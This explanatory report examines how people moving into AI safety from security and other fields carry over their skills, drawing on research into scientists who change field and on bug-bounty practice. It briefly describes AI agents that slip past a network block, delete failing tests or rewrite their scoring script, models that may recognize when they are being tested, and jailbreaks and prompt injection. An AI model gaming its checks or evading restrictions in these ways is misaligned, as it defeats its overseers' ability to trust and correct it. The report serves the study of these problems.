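# Mismatch between imported expertise and the needs of new AI safety subfields

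## The new subfields of AI safety and the people who join them

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of that harm would come from people who misuse a model, some from ordinary malfunction, and some from misalignment, in which a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers did not intend. An AI agent that is told to work offline but gets around a network block to work faster is misaligned in this sense, even if it finishes the task. The field has split into subfields with their own questions and methods, such as the study of agents like this one.

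Most of these subfields are only a few years old and hardly anyone has a degree in them, so the companies, institutes and charities that do the research hire people who trained in other fields, such as computer security, physics, machine learning or philosophy. Imported expertise is the skills, concepts and standards of evidence that these people learned in their earlier field, such as a security tester's skill at breaking into computer systems. Employers want this expertise, and much of it is useful in the new work. But some of it leads people to study the wrong problem, use the wrong measure or rely on the wrong evidence, which this report calls a mismatch.

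### How new capabilities make new research areas

Many questions in AI safety arose only once models became capable enough. There was little reason to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack before models could write working code, and researchers could not study how agents overstep their instructions until agents could carry a task through more than a few steps. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that real examples of safety problems that researchers had only hypothesized are now turning up. When such problems appear, the work needs people before anyone has had time to train them.

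Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internals, which are its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives a toy example with three artificial neurons. A researcher feeds the model text about cats in many contexts, averages each neuron's activations, and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction, and if later activations point the same way, the model is probably processing something about cats. A linear probe is a tool that makes this comparison.

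An interpretability researcher's week consists largely of small experiments. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda recommends working in sprints of one to two weeks, making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments run fast enough, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything. One of his exercises has beginners ask a language model for 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, run a small model on both sets, and subtract the average activations for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones. They then add the difference to the small model's activations while it writes and have another model rate how happy the results sound, which should show an increase.

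Among older fields, neuroscience looks closest to interpretability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares interpretability to both neuroscience and the reverse engineering of computer programs in its recruiting. Interpretability uses the tools of machine learning but has a different aim. Nanda estimates that 99 percent of machine-learning research looks only at a model's inputs and outputs, and measures progress by a rising number without explaining why it rises. Even machine-learning researchers are therefore partly outsiders when they join interpretability.

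Researchers who evaluate dangerous capabilities study what harm a model could do or help with, regardless of how it behaves in ordinary use. They start from a threat model, which describes who or what might cause harm, with which abilities and to what end. An example is a person with a biology degree and no laboratory experience who uses a chatbot to try to produce a pathogen. The researchers then turn the threat model into tasks. In an advertisement for one such job, Anthropic lists writing scripts and prompts that generate test questions, running experiments that inform its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules on the safeguards that more capable models require), and contributing figures and text to papers. Researchers also spend a fair part of any week checking whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a badly posed question.

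This work looks most like making benchmarks, a long-standing craft in machine learning. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or methods. For example, a benchmark might contain a few hundred programming problems and use the share solved as the score. Benchmark makers want to rank models, so a score only needs to put them in the right order. An evaluator, however, has to determine whether a particular model could give real help to the person in the threat model, and a ranking isn't enough to determine that.

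People who study agents that act outside their instructions spend much of their time on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent that has to make a failing test pass might delete the test. To study this, a researcher gives an agent a task in an isolated computer system where cheating is easy, runs it many times, reads the logs, then changes one feature of the setup and runs it again. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic did this with its model Claude Mythos Preview and got results so good that its researchers wondered whether the model could tell it was being tested. They built a linear probe to detect this and found signs of it between 8 and 17 percent of the time. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence when the model may have recognized the test, so people who study agents also need methods from interpretability.

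The nearest older field in this case is computer security, particularly the investigation of break-ins. An AI agent that gains unauthorized access to a system leaves much the same traces as a human intruder.

Employers recruit people with expertise from other fields. Anthropic lists penetration testing and vulnerability research among the experience it welcomes in applicants for a research fellowship. In October 2026 it also invited scholars of philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law to design evaluations for problems without a single checkable answer, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* (2026). Imported expertise can closely match what the new work needs. For example, ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes an engineering student with a background in hardware security who is now mainly interested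 in using hardware to govern AI.

Larger moves are common too. Anthropic required no background in machine learning for a residency aimed at established technical leaders, with applications due in November 2026. It noted that many of the field's senior researchers started as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. That is good evidence that such a switch can work, but poor evidence of how often it works or how long it takes, because the people who tried and left are not among the senior researchers. A pivot is a move away from the subjects of one's earlier work, and its size can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A physics professor who takes up interpretability would score near 1, and a machine-learning researcher who goes from one image-recognition problem to the next would score near 0.

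### Missing skill, mismatch and hiring delay

People can easily blame a newcomer's slow start on the wrong thing. Ruth, an invented example, has spent ten years as a penetration tester, breaking into clients' systems with their permission to find weak points. She is about to join a team of five that studies misbehaving AI agents.

The team has the money for Ruth's post on September 1, and she starts on March 1. Those six months are a hiring delay. The post is empty during that time, so what Ruth knows or doesn't know has no effect on the work.

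In her first weeks, she cannot tell whether an agent that cheats in 7 out of 50 runs is really worse than one that cheats in 4, because she has never learned statistics. This missing skill stops her work, so she notices it at once, asks a colleague for help, and by April 1 knows enough to carry on.

When an agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program, Ruth does what her clients used to pay her for. She reproduces the event, finds the file permission that let the agent delete the test, removes it, writes a clear account and closes the case. The account is accurate and removing the permission is sensible, but her colleagues want to know how training produced this behavior and where else it will turn up. After three months of closed cases, they still don't know. On July 1 one of them notices that the same agent has begun to rewrite the script that calculates its score, and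 Ruth sees what she has been missing. Her skill is real and she has applied it well, but it is a mismatch because it led her to the wrong problem. She spends July learning to design experiments that vary what the agent gains by cheating.

Her ramp-up time, the time from her start date to her first useful work on the subfield's own questions, was five months. She spent one month learning the missing skill. The other four months were correction time, the extra time that a mismatched person needs. Three of them passed before anyone discovered the mismatch, and relearning took the other. The team has had six people on its payroll since March, but its effective capacity, the number of people doing useful work, stayed at five until August.

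The dates are made up, but real teams also discover the three problems in different ways. An employer can see a hiring delay from a list of vacancies, and a person who lacks a skill usually gets stuck and asks for help. Mismatched work is harder to notice because it keeps coming and is competent by the standards of the field it comes from. Recognizing the mismatch takes someone who knows the new subfield well enough to see that the work answers a different question.

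A milder real-life case is the habit of reading papers for months before writing any code, which Nanda calls a common mistake among academic types. Thorough reading serves scholars well in many disciplines, but he argues that beginners in interpretability need hands-on experiments to make sense of what they read. He bases this on his experience as a mentor and gives no figure for how many people lose time this way.

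### The supply of people in 2026

AI safety has plenty of beginners. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of published material compiled in late April, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026 from research fellowships, where newcomers usually carry out a project under a mentor. She does not show how she reached this figure, so it is safest to take it as an order of magnitude. Not all of the graduates will go on to work in the field. MATS, one of the best-known programs, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni did. Zurek doubts that the share is much higher across all late-stage fellowships, those near the end of the training pipeline, and sees several reasons why it could be lower. At 80 percent, 1,600 to 2,000 of the year's graduates would enter the field.

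That is a large number relative to the existing workforce. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Zurek found no reliable 2026 count for the whole field, including institutes, universities and charities. The latest count she trusts dates from 2023, so nobody can say with confidence what the field's percentage growth is.

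MATS Research, the organization behind the MATS program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and reported that technical organizations lack senior people who can supervise juniors. It describes this finding as a synthesis of impressions and does not quantify the gap. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality drops, so employers pick candidates who need hardly any supervision. These overstretched seniors are also the people best placed to notice that a newcomer is solving the wrong problem, so the fewer there are per newcomer, the longer a mismatch is likely to go unnoticed.

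Close supervision seems to bring quick results. Since early 2025, more than 200 people have gone through Anthropic's fellowship, which gives each of them funding and a mentor from the company. By Anthropic's count in autumn 2026, over 65 percent had published work from the fellowship. But a publication does not prove that the work was useful for the subfield's own questions, and results from a program that can choose among many applicants are weak evidence about the average entrant.

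Demand for security skills has stayed high. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 13, 2023 to March 9, 2026. Information security was among the main skills in 18.7 percent of all postings, and in 48.7 percent of the 645 postings from AI companies. These are totals for the whole period, so they don't show whether demand is rising, and the board leaves out jobs that employers fill without advertising. Of the 314 security postings at AI companies, at most 52, about one in six, also had research among the main skills. Most of the demand therefore seems to be for people who protect systems, and moving from such a job to research on model behavior is a bigger change than the shared word "security" suggests.

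Training programs are only beginning to respond. In April, Zurek found very few programs that prepare people for AI security. OpenAI opened a safety fellowship, running from September 2026 to February 2027, to applicants from fields including cybersecurity and the social sciences, but fellows do not get access to the company's internal systems (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, 2026). By November 4, Larkin had added M3, a paid fellowship specifically for senior security professionals, to the *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

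Appeals for more people to join AI safety have grown urgent. In *It's still up to us in 2027* (2026), Rodriguez asks listeners in other careers to plan a switch to the field within the week. She cites a calculation by Claire Zabel of the funder Coefficient Giving that if the switch takes three months, including learning the field, finding a role and getting up to speed, a year leaves nine months of useful work. Three months may be optimistic, given that the thirteen experienced career changers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) called the move the most complicated of their careers. It also allows no time for a mismatch between a newcomer's expertise and the work. Ruth took five months from her first day to her first useful result, which would leave seven months of the year, before subtracting the time she spent looking for a job.

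## What happens to research quality when scientists change field

Ruth's five months are invented, and there is little large-scale data on how long real career changers take. The publication record is the best substitute. When scientists change subjects, their new papers enter the same databases as their old ones, so anyone can compare how other researchers received the two.

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares tens of millions of papers and finds that a paper tends to have less impact the further its authors have moved from their earlier work, a loss it calls the pivot penalty. The data cover all of science and end in 2020, before most AI safety subfields existed, so the study can show whether expertise generally loses value in a move, but not how much it loses when researchers move into interpretability, for example.

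### Measuring the size of a pivot

The measure infers what researchers know from the journals they cite. For each new paper, Hill and colleagues count how often it cites each journal, and they make the same count for everything the author published in the previous three years. Each count is a vector, a list of numbers with one place per journal. If *a* is the vector for the past and *b* the vector for the new paper, then

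pivot size = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The numerator is the product of the two counts for each journal, summed over all journals. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared counts. A new paper that cites the old journals in the old proportions scores 0, and one that cites none of them scores 1.

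Suppose there are only three journals. An author cited them 8, 2 and 0 times in past papers and cites them 2, 2 and 6 times in a new one. The products add up to 16 + 4 + 0 = 20. The lengths of the two vectors are √68 and √44, which multiply to about 54.7. The similarity is 20/54.7, or about 0.37, so the pivot is about 0.63. The author still cites both old journals, but 6 of the 10 new references are to a journal the earlier papers never cited.

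Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One had previously studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines and scored 0.51. The third, who had modeled urban crime data before turning to forecasting the spread of the virus, scored 0.95. A paper's score is the average of its authors' scores.

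When a scientist moves between two of the database's 22 broad fields, their pivot typically rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Even scientists who never change field therefore show considerable movement on this measure. Most of the evidence concerns moves much smaller than a penetration tester's move into research on AI agents.

### How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it ranks in the top 5 percent by citations among papers from the same field and year, so the average hit rate is 5 percent. Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, the hit rate fell from 7.4 percent for the smallest pivots to 2.2 percent for the largest, and other outcomes also fell as pivot size increased.

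| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that become hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | about 30% above | about 55% below |
| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
| Preprints that reach publication within five years | nearly all | about two-thirds |

The last row comes from 1.07 million preprints, which are papers that authors post before any journal has accepted them, from the years 2015 to 2018. Those with the largest pivots were 35 percent less likely to reach publication. Citation figures for published papers leave these failures out. If a third of high-pivot manuscripts never appear, the hit rate per manuscript is closer to 1.5 percent than to 2.2. (Hill and colleagues describe this as a drop of two-thirds, but multiplying by two-thirds removes only one third.)

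Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 93.5 percent of the 153 fields that had enough papers to check. The ten exceptions were small fields that account for 0.18 percent of papers. The same was true for inventors in 91.3 percent of patent classes. In most fields, this penalty has also grown steeper over the decades.

Some of the gap, however, reflects who pivots. Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to change fields, and their next papers might have done badly anywhere. Hill and colleagues checked this by comparing papers by the same person, using 3.7 million author-paper records from 2005 to 2010. A move from 0 to 1 on the pivot scale was associated with a fall in the hit rate of 7.5 percentage points across all authors, but 4.1 points when they compared each author only with himself or herself. Nearly half of the raw association therefore disappears. Fixed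 traits such as talent or a famous doctoral school cannot explain the rest, because they are the same for all of one person's papers, but changing circumstances could. For example, losing a laboratory might cause a scientist both to change subject and to do worse work.

### Unusual combinations and missing conventions

A further result, about which journals papers cite together, suggests what goes wrong in high-pivot papers. Across science, some pairs of journals appear in the same reference list much more often than chance would produce, while others hardly ever do. A paper is novel in this sense if its rarest pairs occur less often than chance would produce, and conventional if its typical pair is common. Earlier research had found that high-impact papers tend to be both, with mostly common pairs and a few unusual ones.

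High-pivot papers usually combine ideas in unusual ways but lack a base in the field's established work, which is roughly how a mismatch would look from the outside. An astronomer who takes up interpretability might bring a technique for separating overlapping signals that nobody there has tried, but leave out comparisons that regular researchers always run because they have learned how easily a result can mislead without them. The employer was hoping for the technique. The missing comparisons are part of the field's shared knowledge of which measures to trust, and a newcomer has no particular reason to look for them.

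This result carries less weight than it first appears to. When Hill and colleagues compared only papers with almost the same conventionality, the middle 2 percent of the range, a full pivot was still associated with a hit rate about 10 points lower, and accounting for novelty as well barely changed that. Combinations of journals therefore capture little of whatever lowers these authors' citations. Reference lists also can't distinguish an author who has never heard of the standard sources, which is a missing skill, from one who knows them but trusts the old field's sources more, which is a mismatch.

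### Retractions and COVID-19

To test for cause and effect, Hill and colleagues looked for events that made scientists move for reasons unrelated to their ability. One such event is the retraction of a paper, usually for error or misconduct. Research that built on the paper loses some of its support, and many of the scientists doing that research change direction.

The team started from 13,455 retracted papers and identified 164,988 authors who had cited one of them before the retraction. They excluded the retracted papers' own authors, whose reputations the retraction could damage directly. For comparison, they took 162,793 authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and who published at a similar rate. They then measured how much each group's pivots and hit rates changed after the retraction, and took the difference between the two changes.

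Relative to the comparison group, the affected authors' pivots grew by 0.025 and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both changes were larger among the 18,505 who had relied more on the retracted paper, citing it more than once. Their pivots grew by 0.037 and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

The loss could come from pivoting, but it could also come directly from the retraction, for example if people were left with half-finished projects that no longer made sense. Its size gives some reason to suspect both. A fall of 0.7 points for a shift of 0.037 implies a fall of 19 points for a full pivot, more than four times the 4.1 points from the within-author comparison. Either a forced move does far more harm than a chosen one, or the pivot did not cause all of the loss.

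A smaller test in psychology gives more reason for doubt. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat the findings of 100 psychology papers from 2008, and 64 failed. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed papers. Their pivots grew by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first, as before, gives a loss of more than 100 percentage points for a full pivot, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise because the group is so small, but it shows how badly the method can go wrong if an event hurts researchers in some way other than by making them pivot. The two tests make it more likely that pivoting itself lowers impact, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

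COVID-19 drew scientists to a new subject, and they published about 95,500 papers on it in 2020. Because the pandemic affected all of science, Hill and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, so they matched similar scientists. One comparison paired 6,406 scientists who began publishing in 2005 and wrote a COVID-19 paper in 2020 with 6,406 who started in the same year and field, had published about as much, and wrote none. The researchers also compared individual scientists' COVID-19 papers with their other papers. Citations had not had time to accumulate, so they scored each paper by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits.

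COVID-19 papers also showed a pivot penalty, but a much less consistent one. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 59.5 percent of the 111 fields that had enough COVID-19 papers to check, compared with 89.5 percent of fields for other papers from 2020. Some of those 111 fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise, and journals were unusually eager to publish on the subject. Still, pandemic research in 2020 is the closest match in these data to a new AI safety subfield, because it was urgent, it appeared suddenly, and researchers from other fields had to do much of it.

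### Teams, funding and the journal

Employers probably can't avoid the penalty just by surrounding a newcomer with experienced colleagues. COVID-19 authors seem to have tried this. Their teams had 1.5 more authors than was normal for their fields, an increase of 28 percent, and they worked with new co-authors unusually often. Papers with larger teams or new co-authors had higher impact, but in both groups high-pivot papers still did worse than low-pivot ones. Funding didn't change this, although grants mostly supported small pivots. A substantial penalty remained when Hill and colleagues adjusted for team size, new co-authors, funding, and the authors' age and earlier success together.

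This finding is discouraging for anyone who expects collaboration alone to solve the problem. However, author lists don't show whether a co-author told the newcomer that the project addressed the wrong question. A co-author may contribute one analysis without ever commenting on the rest of the project, which a supervisor would be expected to review. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the close supervision that AI safety fellowships provide.

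Reputation may also explain part of the penalty, because readers in the new field may not know the author and may pass over a good paper. To test this, the team compared papers that the same author had published in the same journal, where the audience should be much the same. The penalty shrank from 4.1 points to 3.1, about 26 percent, so roughly a quarter of it seems to depend on where the work appears. Even that quarter may not all be prejudice, since editors at better journals may have rejected the high-pivot papers because they were worse.

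### Does a lower citation count mean worse research?

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which doesn't always match its quality. An excellent paper that falls between two fields may get few citations because it has no natural readership. Citations are an even worse measure in AI safety, where an evaluation that leads a company to delay a model may matter a great deal but get few citations.

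Hill and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the decline also appears in outcomes that academic readers don't decide. Later patents are less likely to cite high-pivot papers. Among about 802,000 patents held by listed companies, those with larger pivots also have lower market value, as estimated from the movement of the company's shares on the day of the grant. Neither outcome measures quality directly, but academic readers' bias against newcomers is unlikely to explain all of these results.

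An evaluator for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, praised the data in an earlier version of the study but raised several concerns, which Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarize in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. One was that the rewards of a pivot may arrive late. The published version partly addresses this, because the penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, but these counts would miss a benefit that takes longer than ten years. Another concern was that journals' preferences may have changed. That could explain why the penalty has grown over time, and nothing in the study rules it out.

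The evaluator also asked whether subjects would be better defined by field than by journal. The penalty remains when some 40,000 journals are replaced with 154 fields, but the objection has some merit in computer science. Researchers there publish largely at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so someone who publishes at the same conference every year can appear to change subject. The three largest of the ten exceptional fields are all small branches of computing, and Hill and colleagues suspect that this treatment of proceedings is the reason. The larger branches show the usual penalty, but pivot scores for machine-learning researchers, who supply much of AI safety's workforce, are probably among the least reliable in the data.

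### When outsiders do better

The evaluator's remaining complaint was that the study neglects the benefits of pivoting. Other researchers have found some benefits, and most of these researchers measure disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the works it built on, which suggests that it has replaced those works. For example, a paper is fairly disruptive if ten later papers cite it and only two of those also cite its sources.

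Yang (2025), in *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, studied 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers. In that study, according to the literature survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in topic switching made a paper 39 percent more likely to be disruptive. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, reached a similar conclusion from whole careers. They measured how quickly scientists add new fields as they publish more. The number of fields grows roughly as *N*^β, where *N* is the number of papers, and a high β marks a generalist. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, while a physicist who stayed within a few specialties has 0.23.

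Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, generalists were more likely than specialists to produce highly disruptive papers at every career stage. Late in their careers, generalists were about as disruptive as specialists at the start of theirs. Generalists also published fewer papers per year throughout their careers. The sample excludes scientists whose careers ended early because they changed fields.

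These findings are all compatible with the pivot penalty. A paper may replace its predecessors for a small readership without coming near the top 5 percent by citations, and the same survey lists evidence that highly disruptive papers increasingly fail to attract many citations. A lifelong habit of moving also differs from one large move, because the habitual mover has had practice at being a beginner. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), an analysis of 41 million papers, found that papers with more novel combinations of sources tend to be less disruptive, even among papers by the same authors. The results therefore don't support the hope that the unusual combinations in high-pivot papers are unrecognized breakthroughs.

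The best evidence in favor of outsiders comes from contests. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, examined 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their laboratories and then posted online for anyone to attempt. More than 12,000 scientists took part. Solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise was from the problem's field, and the judges did not know who had submitted each solution.

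Blind judging removes the reputation problem. Solvers also chose which problems to attempt, so those from distant fields presumably entered when they had a promising idea. More important for mismatch, the company had already decided what the problem was and what would count as a solution, so outsiders could not waste months on the wrong question or the wrong measure. A newcomer to a young AI safety subfield seldom gets a problem defined this way, and working out what to ask is often most of the job. The contests suggest that imported expertise is most useful when someone who knows the subfield writes the problem statement.

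### Why expertise fails to carry over

Two older theories offer different reasons for the penalty. *How General Is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) argues that much of what people learn at work is task-specific human capital, meaning skill at particular tasks such as calculating, negotiating or repairing machines. People who change occupation keep the value of their skill at the tasks the two jobs share. In German data on workers' careers and the tasks in each occupation, people mostly moved to jobs with similar tasks, and more so as they gained experience. Task-specific skill accounted for up to 52 percent of wage growth. The paper presents skills as more portable overall than economists had assumed.

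On this account, a penetration tester who joins a team studying AI agents can still use their ability to read logs, but not their talent for persuading clients to fix things. The unused skill does no harm, and the newcomer is at worst no better than a beginner.

Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility*, argues that as people become expert, the mental frameworks through which they understand their domain grow more stable, which he calls cognitive entrenchment. Entrenchment makes them quick and accurate on familiar problems, but it can also make them mistake an unfamiliar problem for a familiar one and leave them slow to drop a solution that no longer fits. Dane expects it to be weaker in people whose domain keeps changing and in those who regularly pay attention to matters outside it. The paper is theoretical and reports no new data.

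Missing skill follows from the first theory and mismatch from the second. The theories also make different predictions about seniority. If entrenchment were the main cause of the pivot penalty, moving should hurt long-serving scientists more than recent graduates. The evidence is mixed. Among everyone who published a paper in 2010, Hill and colleagues found that each extra year of career age made the penalty about 1.6 percent steeper. They call this small, although over twenty years it adds up to about a third. But when they compared papers by the same person and looked only at authors with equal recent output, the penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career and 3.1 points after ten years or more. The margins of error overlap, so the safest conclusion is that the penalty exists at every career stage and that seniority does not obviously make it worse.

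Other findings fit entrenchment somewhat better. Lin and colleagues found that the reference a scientist cites most often usually dates from early in their career, and that this attachment is weaker in generalists. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with a higher share of first-time authors tend to write more disruptive papers. First-time authors have little to unlearn, but they are also new to research itself, so their success shows only that inexperience doesn't prevent disruptive work, not how experts perform after changing fields.

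### Recovery time and fields without incumbents

The pivot penalty describes how individual papers perform. A researcher's first paper after changing field may do badly and the fifth may do well, and an employer needs to know how many months that improvement takes. Hill and colleagues did not measure this. They also left out anyone with fewer than five publications, which excludes many of the engineers and security testers whom AI safety employs.

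Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined 171,347 applications to PhD programs at a large American university, 38.5 percent of them from people whose last degree was in another subject. Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized move had a 10.7 percent lower chance of graduating at any given point than those who had stayed in their field, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 19 percent. If that chance were constant over time, the movers would take about 12 percent longer to graduate. The typical delay is probably shorter because graduations bunch around the end of a program, and the 10.7 percent figure also includes students who never finish. Movers published about as much as the others and earned about as many citations. Early in a career, changing field therefore appears to delay researchers more than it harms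 their work. But the university selected these students from a much larger pool, and it may have rejected the least prepared movers.

Large moves have become more common since the older data on their harms were collected. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found that the average pivot rose from 0.226 in 2022 to 0.242 in 2025, and from 0.223 to 0.256 among advanced researchers. The study could not establish whether language models caused the increase, and it did not examine whether the work's impact changed. A model that explains unfamiliar terms and writes unfamiliar code should make missing skills easier to acquire. It probably helps less when a scientist's expertise doesn't fit the new field's needs, because people seldom notice this mismatch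 in their own work.

Measures of this kind can also miss the penalty for changing fields when the subfield is brand-new. A hit is a paper that is cited more than 95 percent of the others in its field and year, so 5 percent of papers are hits regardless of the field's overall quality. In an established discipline, newcomers are compared with incumbents who know the subject, and their lower score shows how much the move has hurt their work. In a three-year-old subfield, almost everyone recently came from another field. If they all spent their first year on the wrong problem, one paper in twenty would still be a hit, and the citation data would show no penalty. Finding out how long people in AI safety take to become useful requires records of when they started and when they completed each piece of work.

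## Security specialists and the treatment of model misbehavior as a bug

Ruth, the penetration tester, mistakenly treated each piece of misbehavior as a bug and closed the case. Security specialists learn this habit from a routine for handling software flaws. The routine works very well on ordinary programs, but its steps rest on assumptions that may not hold for a trained model.

### From report to closed case

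Suppose a customer of an online shop changes the invoice number in a web address, sees a stranger's invoice, and reports the problem. An engineer at the shop reproduces the flaw by repeating her steps. He then reads the code and finds that the page checks whether a visitor has logged in, but not whether the invoice belongs to that visitor. He writes a small patch to add the missing check, tests it by repeating the customer's steps with a few variations, and closes the case.

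The engineer makes four assumptions, all of which hold for the invoice page. Reproducing the flaw makes sense only if the same steps give the same result each time. He reads the code because he assumes the cause is in a particular place. He patches, tests and closes the bug because he assumes a fix can be complete, so that nobody has to come back to it. He also has an outside attacker in mind throughout, because he judges the flaw's severity by what a stranger could do with it.

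OpenAI's security bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The company promises to validate reports and fix confirmed flaws, and it credits the first person to report a flaw that leads to a change in code or configuration. It sends reports of model misbehavior to a separate form, on the grounds that these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

Many companies draw a similar line. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36 percent offered no way to report a flaw and only 18 percent mentioned AI issues. The vendors that mentioned AI issues nearly always accepted reports of problems that also occur in ordinary software, but were much less willing to accept reports about what a model writes, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.

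| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

When vendors gave a reason for an exclusion, they cited a lack of measurable impact eight times, normal model behavior seven times, poor reproducibility five times and the absence of a direct fix twice. The last three reasons describe cases where the routine's assumptions fail. The numbers are small, however, and vendors have another motive for excluding jailbreaks, which are plentiful and would each cost a bounty.

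### The four assumptions and a trained model

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request may get a bad answer one time and a good one the next. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty, for safety problems, and required that any attack that hijacks a user's agent work at least 50 percent of the time. This threshold makes reports easy to check, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which is still a danger to anyone whose agent reads ten such messages.

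*We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* describes an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 whose organizers paid for reports that a model had violated its model card, the developer's published description of what it should do. Reporters had to support each claim with a set of test cases. This is a better requirement than reproducing the behavior because it addresses how often the behavior happens and in what circumstances, which is what researchers on misbehaving agents ask.

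Finding the cause is harder still. The invoice page lacked one check, and a programmer could see where it belonged. A model's behavior comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, and nobody wrote the rule it appears to follow. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that this makes flaws harder to identify precisely, although they can still be easy to exploit. Interpretability may eventually help, but current tools such as linear probes fall well short of locating a fault that someone can correct.

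Developers usually respond to misbehavior with more training, which makes it rarer in situations like those they trained on. They cannot test every possible sentence, so they cannot be sure the behavior is gone. Image recognition has a similar problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have made little progress on these in more than a decade. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) warns that a safety fix may introduce a subtler way around the same defenses. Developers therefore have to repeat their tests after every round of training.

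The assumption of an outside attacker causes a different problem. When an agent deletes a failing test, there is no attacker, and there may be nowhere to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that four, including Anthropic's and Google's, accept only vulnerabilities, which in security means weaknesses that could lead to an incident. The paper's own reporting form accepts any flaw. It has separate questions about whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, so a person can report a cheating agent even if both answers are no.

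Security specialists do have experience with flaws that nobody can fully repair. Sinha and colleagues give two examples. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors with no general patch. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In both cases, specialists block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other defenses around the weak part. Someone who has worked on processors or internet routing may therefore adapt to AI models faster than someone who has worked on web applications, where a complete fix is normal.

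### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that many security professionals with a web background misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it resembles SQL injection. His post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, appeared on the NCSC's site on December 8, 2025. He bases the claim on conversations with colleagues and gives no count, so the post is good evidence that the confusion exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

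SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A website with a customer search box might build its command by inserting whatever the visitor types into "find the customer named ...". If a visitor types SQL instead of a name, a carelessly built site passes it along as part of the command, and the database runs it. A stranger can then read or change the whole database through the search box.

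The complete fix is the parameterized query. The site sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The command is already set, so the database can use the text only as a name to look up. Whatever the visitor types, including input nobody has thought of, the worst result is that no customer has that name.

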